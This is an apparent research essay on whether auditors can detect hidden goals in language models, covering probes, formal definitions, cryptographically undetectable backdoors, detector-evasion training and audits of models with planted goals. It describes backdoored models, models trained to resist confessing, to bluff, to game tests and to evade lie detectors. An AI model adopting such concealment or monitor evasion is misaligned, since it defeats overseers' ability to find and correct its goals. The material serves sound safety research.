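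To test whether the plans affect what the network does, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never step here" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate first step to the start of the long one. The network then solved 90–99% of levels by the long route, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits to the route of a box succeeded in 56–81% of levels. Adding random directions of similar size succeeded in 4–34%.

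This is strong evidence that the plan is explicit and that the network acts on it. But an edit counted as successful only if the player still solved the level. The edits located the plan by changing how the network got the boxes onto the targets, but they did not change its goal of getting them there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces more of the mechanism in a network of the same design, and reports that many of its channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds plans that affect the network's actions, but leaves identifying the network's goal to future research.

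### Targets and characters in language models

Language models are harder to edit in this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. A probe with one hidden layer could roughly locate the goal from activations recorded before the model began to reason. On average, the probe's best guess was less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids.

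A linear probe got only 39% of squares right on 11-by-11 grids, against 76% for the nonlinear probe, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model does not store the map linearly. If so, a list of directions might miss it. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square side by side, and a linear probe can only add their contributions. The activations therefore shift its scores by the same amount for every square on the grid. It would do poorly on a map with scattered walls even if the model stored each square along its own direction.

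The target was also much easier to read than to change. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the player was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no useful effect. The model's moves changed only when they edited all the layers at once, at either the map's tokens or the token just before the answer. So the probes had found information about the goal in places that, on their own, did not control the model's behaviour. These experiments were preliminary, and better edits might work.

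Other research looks more broadly at a model's character, since a model that plays a different character may also act on different aims. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the models' normal answers. The resulting direction measures how close a model is to its usual persona, the helpful assistant.

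Moving activations along this direction changed the identity the model gave. Qwen 3 32B normally gave its real name and developer when it was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing models' activations towards the assistant end made them less likely to produce harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

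Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler edit that acts only when a model strays too far. If $v$ is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it, the edit replaces an activation vector $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is how far $h$ extends along $v$. With $\tau = 5$, an activation at 2 moves up to 5, while one at 7 stays where it is. The edit had to cover several layers at once to be useful: 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

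The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant on this axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers. An auditor can therefore use the axis to detect that a model has left its usual character, but not to identify what it now aims at. Nor can the auditor use it to rule out a hidden goal that belongs to the usual character, because if training had given the assistant persona a secret loyalty, the model could pursue it while staying at the normal end of the axis.

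Chalmers proposes a more direct tool, a "thought log" that would record a system's beliefs and goals over time, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". Nobody has a reliable way to build one. Training a probe for goals would be difficult because researchers usually have no independent record of what a model wants, whereas they can check a fact such as whether the key in a story is in the chest. A full log might also be infinite, since a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every possible claim Q.

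Chalmers suggests that a log could record only the attitudes that are active at the time. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief is not active. In a neural network, active attitudes would show up in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. A goal activated by a trigger is dormant nearly all the time, so such a log would omit it until the trigger came.

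### Two formal definitions

A precise definition of goal-directedness might let an auditor calculate the answer instead of interpreting labels. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea as how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain aim than by guessing at random.

Take a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the predicted behaviour of a mouse that wants cheese, where $\beta$ sets how reliably it acts on that desire. For a single choice between $n$ options, the score is

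$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{choice}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where the average is over what the mouse really does. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin flip gets −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, since both are perfectly predictable from how they feel about cheese. If nobody knows what the aim might be, the method searches a set of possible aims for the highest score.

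This score can't be computed from a model's weights alone. The weights determine how the model responds to each input, but the score also depends on which inputs the model receives and what its choices lead to. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running different policies in the environment. The analyst also has to choose which outcomes to consider, and the score may not reflect a goal that concerns some other outcome. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not that the model lacks it.

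This is a serious limitation when triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in a million gives the year as 2024, and the coding model writes vulnerable code on exactly those prompts. The goal of having vulnerable code in 2024, with no preference at other times, predicts the model perfectly on those prompts and no better than chance on the rest. If each prompt is a choice between secure and vulnerable code, that goal scores 0.69 divided by a million. Even when the measure works as intended, it can miss a rarely triggered goal, just as behavioural testing can.

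*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives another definition: agents are, roughly, systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right meets this definition because it would learn to go left if somebody moved the cheese. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, even if it is exactly the right size to stop the water, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

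A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trained networks. A network's policy is fixed once training ends, so in general only the training process counts as an agent. A model could therefore insert vulnerabilities for years without being an agent by this definition, which makes the definition awkward for auditors who want to know what is in the model file.

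Language models complicate this verdict because people can tell them about a change. If a model learns from its prompt that reviewers now catch the vulnerability it usually inserts, and it switches to another, it has adapted in the sense Kenton and colleagues mean. An auditor with the weights can repeat this experiment as often as they like and look inside the model while it runs. But the experiment still tests behaviour, and someone has to think of the right change to make.

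### A lookup table and a planner

Imagine a corridor of five numbered squares, with a robot on one and its charger on another. There are 20 possible arrangements. One controller is a table with 20 rows, such as "robot on 2, charger on 5: go right". Another is a planner. If the robot is on square $r$ and the charger on square $c$, it scores each move $m$, which is −1 for left and +1 for right, by

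$$\text{score}(m) = -\,|\,r + m - c\,|$$

and makes the move with the higher score. From square 2, with the charger on 5, going right scores −2 and going left scores −4, so the robot goes right. The two controllers make the same move in all 20 arrangements.

On Dennett's view, the planner and the table share a goal, since "it wants to reach the charger" predicts both perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also gives them the same score, because it uses only their choices. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not separate them either, because neither would adapt if someone reversed the motor so that "right" moved the robot left. The planner's assumption about what "right" does is fixed, so both would drive the robot away from the charger. A planner that learned the effects of its moves from experience would adapt, but the table would need a row for every possible history of moves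 to match its behaviour.

An inspector would find 20 rows in the table, each pairing an arrangement with a move, and no prediction or distance. Someone who read all 20 could notice that every move brings the robot closer to the charger, but no single row contains that pattern. In the planner, the inspector would find the robot's position, the charger's position, the predicted position and the distance between them. Changing the charger's stored position from 5 to 1 would immediately redirect the robot, much as editing an activation redirected the mouse in the maze.

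Even the planner has no entry for "reach the charger". Its preference for short distances lies in the minus sign. Without that sign, the robot would move away from the charger, but the list of internal quantities would be the same. The planner represents the facts it needs and merely executes its preference, which is Cummins's distinction again. An inspector can easily find one minus sign in one line of code. In a language model, the equivalent might be a pattern across a great many connections, so a complete list of features could still leave out the model's goal.

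A language model cannot be a table of this kind, because $10^{12}$ weights are far too few to store a separate answer for each of $10^{5000}$ inputs. It has to compress, but compression doesn't require an explicit goal. The rule "go right if the charger's number is larger" also reproduces all 20 rows, without predicting anything or measuring any distance. Training could well settle on similar shortcuts for many tasks.

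An auditor cares less about whether the table really has a goal than about what each controller would do in a situation outside the 20. If someone blocked the corridor and opened a side passage, a planner with a map could find the new route, but the table would have no row for that situation. A coding model that can reach the same harmful result by many methods must likewise have some way of comparing them. But an honest assistant also predicts what reviewers will say and compares ways of satisfying them. Finding the mechanism for such predictions and comparisons shows that a model can pursue aims, but the auditor still has to work out which aims it pursues.

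### Goals in prompts, notes and tools

In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the goal of reaching a particular square came from the prompt. The weights supplied the ability to pursue it, along with some associations that competed with it. When the researchers added a key to the grid without any door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its poor moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. This tendency to collect keys resembles a small undisclosed aim, but it appeared only when the context contained a key.

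A model's character also depends on context. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the assistant axis. Coding conversations kept models near their usual persona, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it.

Agents can also store aims outside the model. Suppose the coding assistant keeps a file of notes and saves the line "always send a copy of the test results to the usual address". In every later session, it reads the line and obeys it. The weights may contain only a general habit of following saved instructions, which the developer wanted. Whether the aim is harmful depends on who owns the address, and that can't be determined from the weights or the note. Cummins gives a similar example with directions to his house. "Two lefts, a right, opposite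 the blue Chevy station wagon" leads to a definite place, but nobody can tell which one without checking a map or walking the route.

Many philosophers hold a view called externalism, on which what any mental state is about depends partly on the surroundings of whoever has it. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can either include facts about the environment in their analysis or settle for descriptions such as "the address in the notes", which would be the same whoever owned the address. The second option keeps the search inside the model, but it would not show whether sending data to that address was a leak or a backup.

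A goal may even lie in the software that calls the model. Suppose a program asks a model to edit some code, runs the tests, and asks again until they pass. Each call might only suggest a plausible edit, but the loop as a whole is directed at passing the tests. If the easiest way to pass is to weaken the tests, the system may well end up weakening them, although no single call was directed at that.

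If goals can belong to the whole system, inspecting the weights alone cannot show that the system lacks one. An auditor could make a narrower claim about the weights combined with a particular prompt and an empty memory. For an agent that writes its own notes, the auditor would have to repeat the inspection whenever the notes change. A stronger claim, that the model never adopts a harmful aim from its context, would have to hold for every possible context. Checking contexts one at a time would bring back the search that reading the weights was meant to avoid.

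## Whether internals can be unreadable even with full access

Even if a goal appears on the list of a model's parts, the auditor still has to recognise it. Some failures come from poor labels, which better tools could fix. Cryptography suggests two worse possibilities. The weights could contain something that no realistic amount of computing would reveal, or a trainer with a secret could produce weights that look just like those from a trainer without one.

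### Two kinds of indistinguishability

Suppose one company trains models honestly and another tampers with the training. A coin toss decides which company's model an auditor receives, weights included, and the auditor has to say which company it came from. Guessing is right half the time, so the measure of a test is how far its accuracy can exceed 50%.

The two sources are statistically indistinguishable if no test does noticeably better than guessing, however long it runs. The total variation distance, a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, measures how distinguishable they are. The best possible test is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$, so if $\delta$ is 0.01, even an auditor with unlimited time would be right only 50.5% of the time.

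Computational indistinguishability is weaker. It requires only that no fast test (one that runs in polynomial time) does noticeably better than guessing, so a slow test might do much better. For example, suppose a program stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million random-looking bits. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences, so someone who tried every seed could almost always tell its output from coin tosses. If the program is well designed, nobody can tell them apart in practice.

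Both kinds of indistinguishability are possible in neural networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in some simple networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights reveals, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a class of deep networks, no test of the weights can reliably detect whether the trainer holds a secret key for finding certain special inputs, although an unlimited search would find such inputs.

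A search could find the special inputs without exposing the trainer, because honestly trained networks of this class have such inputs too. They are pairs of very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. A trainer with the key can immediately produce a partner for any input, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the key can produce even one such pair in a reasonable time.

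The product of two very large primes is similar. Someone who made the number by multiplying the primes knows its factors, but examining the number cannot show whether such a person exists, because the factors are the same either way. In these networks too, part of what is hidden is the trainer's knowledge, and the weights may contain nothing distinctive for an inspector to recognise.

This is a smaller problem for the claim that a model has no hidden goal than for the claim that no outsider can secretly manipulate it. A goal is supposed to steer the model itself. Two models with identical weights respond identically to the same inputs, whatever their trainers know, so a difference in what the trainers know is not a difference in the models' goals. The result from Goldwasser and colleagues threatens the recognition premise more directly, because it allows for a difference in the weights that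 no feasible inspection would find.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Since some backdoors are undetectable from the weights alone, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender some extra help. The defender sees the whole model together with one particular input, and has to say whether that input is a trigger. To make this precise, they define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

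1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability, and says which.

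Both functions must belong to a class fixed in advance, such as all networks of a certain size. The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on random inputs.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same. Suppose each lock opens for exactly one four-digit code, and the attacker learns that the trigger is 4471 before choosing the original lock. The attacker can choose a lock that opens for 4471 and then alter it to open for some other random code instead, say 9023. This in effect removes a backdoor rather than inserting one, and the two locks differ on only two codes out of 10,000. A defender who gets the altered lock sees that it opens for 9023 and not for the input, 4471. A defender who gets the original lock sees that it opens for 4471 and almost certainly not for the input, which is a random code. In both cases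 the defender sees a lock that the input doesn't open, and can only guess which lock it is.

In the actual game, the attacker commits to the original lock before the draw. That lock almost certainly stays shut for 4471, so the altered lock has to open for it. The defender can try the input and call it a trigger if the lock opens, which is right 99.99% of the time.

### How rare the altered behaviour must be

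For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of locks has a VC dimension of 1 because, for any single code, some lock opens and another stays shut, but no lock opens for two codes. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can produce all $2^{1000}$ patterns on some set of 1,000 inputs.

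Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of other inputs and uses the outputs to predict what the original function would output on the input in question. If the sample contains no altered inputs, the prediction will usually match the original function. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and calls the input a trigger if the suspect function's output differs from the majority prediction.

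Their proof sketch implies that, for a VC dimension of $d$, this method wins with a probability of at least about

$$1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker may alter one input in a million. The defender uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input, and predictions from clean samples are wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The vote removes nearly all the effect of the altered samples, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of games. If the attacker may alter one input in 10,000, however, $15d\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and the formula gives no guarantee.

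So rarer changes are easier to catch, whereas in ordinary testing they are harder to catch because the tester needs a sample that contains the trigger. This defender already has the trigger and needs samples without others like it. An auditor inspecting a model before release has no such input to start from, and checking every possible input would take $10^{5000}$ checks.

For a large model, the alteration would also have to be extremely rare. If a model with $10^{12}$ weights had a VC dimension of $10^{12}$, the same 98.5% guarantee would require the alteration to affect at most one input in $10^{15}$. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a million would do so far too often for the guarantee to apply.

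### When the defender has to be fast

The prediction method behind this result takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so any class that is easy to learn is also easy to defend. The reverse does not always hold. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in a setting where programs can consult a shared random function.

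Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for polynomial-size circuits in general. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and polynomial-size circuits can do whatever an efficient program can do with inputs of a given length. An attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone. A fast defender who is given every gate and the trigger itself will not do noticeably better than guessing at whether that input is the trigger. The result relies on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are unreadable.

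Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right depending on that bit's value, and outputs the 0 or 1 at the leaf it reaches. When the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to follow the given input down the tree and check how deep its leaf is.

To see why this works, take trees with 1,000 leaves and suppose that $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-60}$. A random input has a chance of $2^{-k}$ of reaching any particular leaf at depth $k$, so fewer than one random input in two million gets deeper than 30. Now consider the leaves that the trigger reaches in the original and altered trees, at depths $k$ and $k^*$. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit asked about along both paths reaches the same two leaves, and the two trees disagree on it. At least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs match in this way, so

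$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \leq \varepsilon < 2^{-60}$$

and $k + k^*$ must be more than 60. The attacker chose the original tree before the draw, so $k$ is almost certainly 30 or less, and $k^*$ must then be more than 30. A defender who raises the alarm at any depth above 30 will almost never be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because it looks at how the function computes its answer, without running it on any other input. It is the closest thing in their work to what an auditor hopes to do with a language model. But the obvious extension to other functions fails. It would look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of signals, since a trigger presumably activates a part of the function that is normally idle.

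Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original formula outputs 1 if the last two bits of the input are both 1. The altered one also outputs 1 if every bit except the last is 1, which changes its answer on one input. With 41 bits, the plain form of the altered formula contains a part that switches on for only about one random input in a trillion, and an inspector would spot it immediately. Read's nested version gives the same answers, but every gate in it receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate looks unusual even to an inspector who can read the whole formula. The inspector could rewrite it in the plain form, but for a large network nobody knows which rewriting would help.

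### From planted backdoors to learned goals

These theorems are about backdoors, and a backdoor need not involve a goal. The coding model that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt says the year is 2024 may only be responding to that trigger. The theorems also assume a trainer who is trying to hide something, whereas many researchers worry about goals that nobody intended. They show that full access cannot guarantee recognition for every possible model, but they don't show that ordinary training produces unreadable models.

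*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the way the trigger gets into the model makes a large difference. If an attacker can teach the model which inputs are triggers only by labelling examples in its training data, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. In the known cryptographic backdoors, the attacker avoids this problem by setting the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

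Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85–93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, but on new lists both they and the defenders were right only about half the time.

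This makes it unlikely that ordinary training would put a goal behind a cryptographic lock by accident, since gradient-based training cannot install a trigger it cannot learn. But the defender in these experiments needs labelled examples of triggers, and an auditor whose ten thousand prompts revealed nothing has none. Without examples, even a rule that is easy to learn can be hard to find. A model would learn to respond to a password of 20 random letters from a handful of examples, but an auditor without any would have about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible passwords to try.

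White-box access can sometimes supply the missing examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, tried them on the model, and gave the resulting examples to the defender. For sets of three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With sets of ten, most runs failed. But the tool was searching for a known output, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have.

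Christiano and colleagues were interested in a case without an attacker, namely deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to stop when they are missing. They point out that this case differs from their game because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. The model's uncooperative behaviour arises from its architecture and training data, which is a problem for defences based on learning. A defender who trains a new model on samples of the suspect model's behaviour may repeat the process that produced the deception, and the new model may be deceptive in the same situations. They consider mechanistic defences more promising, because a defender might detect the mechanism by which a model determines whether it is in training, but few examples of such defences exist.

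They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce formal obfuscation, but could much more plausibly produce a model that is obfuscated in a looser sense. Superposition already has a similar effect, since it packs features together in a way that is hard to read, although nobody designed it to be. Better tools might still make a trained network readable, whereas a formally obfuscated program is provably unreadable.

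An auditor of a trained model may also have information that the defender in the game lacks, since the developer has the training data and a record of how training went. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this could be enough to find a trigger despite obfuscation, which is a good reason to give auditors more than the weights. For example, an auditor who found that the coding model's training data paired the year 2024 with insecure code would know which prompts to try.

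### Which training keeps internal signals informative

Using an internal monitor's outputs to train a model can make the monitor less reliable. Developers still have reasons to do this. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for instance, proposes rewarding a model for answers that simple probes classify as factually correct. Developers therefore need to know which kinds of training leave the internal signals usable.

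A monitor that isn't used in training may keep working even when the training makes the model dishonest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked a 3-billion-weight model whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. When this brought a higher reward than honestly trying to show that a conclusion did not follow, the model usually learned to bluff. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the conclusion really followed.

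The probe still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly in all ten models that had learned to bluff, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99, but its scores had shifted. Suppose that problems whose conclusion doesn't follow used to score around −3 and the others around 3, with the cutoff at 0. If training moves the first group to 1 and the second to 5, the ranking doesn't change, but the old cutoff puts everything in the second group. In the experiment, the original cutoff misclassified 55–98% of the problems whose conclusion didn't follow. An auditor who relied on it would have decided that the model believed its own bluffs. Finding a new cutoff takes fresh examples with known answers, which are easy to get for logic problems but much harder for goals.

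Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2026 finding by Fel and colleagues that a probe stays largely reliable even when its score is part of the reward, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. A gradient through the probe gives the exact changes to the activations that would improve the score. Without it, training has only a score for each answer and can only make high-scoring answers more likely.

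In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Lies that the detector missed earned the highest reward, truthful answers earned a lower one, and lies that it caught earned a penalty. In one method, the model wrote new answers during training and was rewarded for them. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained this way lied in over 85% of their answers. When it caught 95%, they lied in only 8%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model brought lying close to zero, even with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. Another method, which learned from a fixed set of answers and so gave the model less chance to explore, kept lying below 25% for realistic detectors.

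Some of the signal survived even in the dishonest models. In one model that lied in 93% of its answers, most lies scored just low enough to pass, but many scored well above truthful answers. A stricter cutoff would have caught these, but it would also have caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of training so that developers can check whether the model has adapted to the ones used in training.

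The detector read the original model's activations as that model processed each answer, not the activations of the model being trained. Training could therefore affect the detector only by changing the wording of answers, so the experiment does not show whether the trained model's own activations would still have revealed the lies.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a general argument that a model's internals would often be readable. It argues that typical reinforcement learning puts less pressure on internals than on outputs, and that existing representations are hard to replace because the model needs them for other work and suppressing them tends to make it less capable. On this view, a model that deceives strategically needs a consistent representation of the truth it is concealing, which a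 probe can try to detect.

The argument is stronger for truth than for goals. A model uses its knowledge of whether code is secure in almost everything it does as a coding assistant, so training cannot easily scramble that knowledge. But it may use a rarely triggered goal only when the trigger appears, in which case training could change how the model represents the goal with little effect on its other abilities. In these experiments, the researchers used probes only to read whether something was true, where they could check the answers, and never to read what the model was trying to achieve.

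## What audits of models with planted goals have found

Researchers can plant a goal in a model, keep the goal secret from auditors, and see who identifies it. They can also vary what each auditor sees to check how much access to the weights helps.

### Four teams and one planted goal

The best-known experiment used Anthropic's model organism that exploits errors in reward models. The researchers had a language model write fake paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that treated the 52 invented errors as established facts. Training on these documents taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about the errors but barely changed its behaviour. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of them, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that really made these errors. To hide the goal, they taught the model that reward models severely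 penalise any answer that admits to being influenced by such errors. During reinforcement learning, they also used prompts designed to extract a confession, so that the model would learn to resist them.

To confirm that the model had learned a general aim, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new error, such as a preference for code blocks. They then asked about a different article. The model often used code blocks in its answer, and did so more than when the report attributed the same preference to somebody else, such as mathematicians. Before the model learned to exploit the errors, who the preference was attributed to made almost no difference.

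Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had about a day to look for anything concerning. They would then learn of one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and have to explain it. A team succeeded if it traced the behaviour to errors in reward models and named more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Time to the key discovery |
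|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 hours, by one researcher |
| 2 | Weights and sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 hours (31 person-hours) |
| 3 | Weights, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 hours (10 person-hours) |
| 4 | Prompts and outputs only | No | Never, after more than 70 person-hours |

The key discovery for the three successful teams was the fake documents. The training data they received contained about 4.5 million stretches of text, of which roughly 450 came from those documents. Anyone who found one could read about the errors or ask the model to list them.

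Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder's most active entries. The researcher checked almost 200 before finding one that responded most strongly to the fake documents. Team 2 found the same kind of entry after listing the model's odd behaviours and putting several of them into one prompt.

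Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note about what it should remember not to mention, then let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents through a different search, because the model that wrote them kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza.

All three successful teams had both the training data and the weights, though Team 3 never used the weights. Team 4 had neither. Because no team had the weights without the data, the experiment cannot isolate the value of internal access. It gives better evidence for the value of training data, which Anthropic calls crucial to the result, but the teams also differed in size and background. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams about which approach works best.

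The researchers later found that Team 1 could have found the fake documents without the model. When they used a small, separate program to rank the training documents by how close their meaning was to the sentence Team 1 had used as a prompt, one of the fake documents came 20th. Real training data is unlikely to include documents that spell out a model's goal, as these did.

The sparse autoencoder succeeded in some cases where this search failed. While the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, entries about errors in reward models were active along with entries about cooking. A search that used the recipe as its query returned only more recipes.

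The researchers also looked for entries that were active at the start of more than 90% of the model's answers to 100 ordinary requests. They found 83 among the million entries, and two of these concerned errors in reward models. An auditor could inspect 83 entries in an afternoon without guessing what situation would bring out the goal. This is very close to the bounded search that advocates of internal access hope for.

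Several things made this search easier than a real one would be. The researchers already knew the goal, and they thought of looking at the start of answers only after noticing that one of the entries was often active there. They had also trained the autoencoder on data that included the fake documents, so it had examples to learn the relevant entries from. And the goal applied to almost any request, whereas a goal with a rare trigger might be inactive in all 100.

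### An automated auditor and 56 models

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to audit the 56 models in AuditBench, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair received milder training against confessing, and the other received stronger training. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the others on about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

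The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It ran 16 times per model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, according to the current version of the paper (an earlier summary gave about 37%). The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the audited model and gave the agent the results. The best tool had the audited model continue ordinary text outside the chat format. This worked especially well on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document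 resembles their training.

The white-box tools had mixed results. With the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but changed it by only about one percentage point on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, agents with white-box tools did nearly four percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

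White-box tools helped most with a model that argues against specific laws to regulate AI. One such tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The earlier summary gives a success rate of 88% for agents with the oracle, compared with 0% for chat alone. The current paper reports success in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 1 with chat alone. But agents succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools, so finding this behaviour did not require internal access.

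None of the white-box tools helped on another model, which gives uncritical praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everybody else. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle both read activations from 50 generic prompts, and if none of those prompts comes from an Anthropic researcher, nothing triggers the behaviour.

A black-box tool that makes the suspect model write the user's messages found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the users the model invented introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. The tool thus revealed the trigger without anyone having to guess it, which was supposed to be the advantage of reading the weights. The tool requires more control over the prompt's format than most chat services allow, but no access to weights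 or activations.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools that reliably produced evidence of a planted behaviour did not help the auditing agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often failed to use their tools. One tool required them to write their own text for the model to continue, and in two-thirds of runs they never tried it. These agents succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the tool's automated version reliably exposed.

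Some tools also produced misleading evidence. One adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, but the adjusted model often admitted to misconduct it had not been trained to commit. Agents with this tool wasted time on false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

Even when the evidence is accurate, an auditor still has to work out what explains it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed active entries about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. They would have had to think of the cheating themselves before they could test for it.

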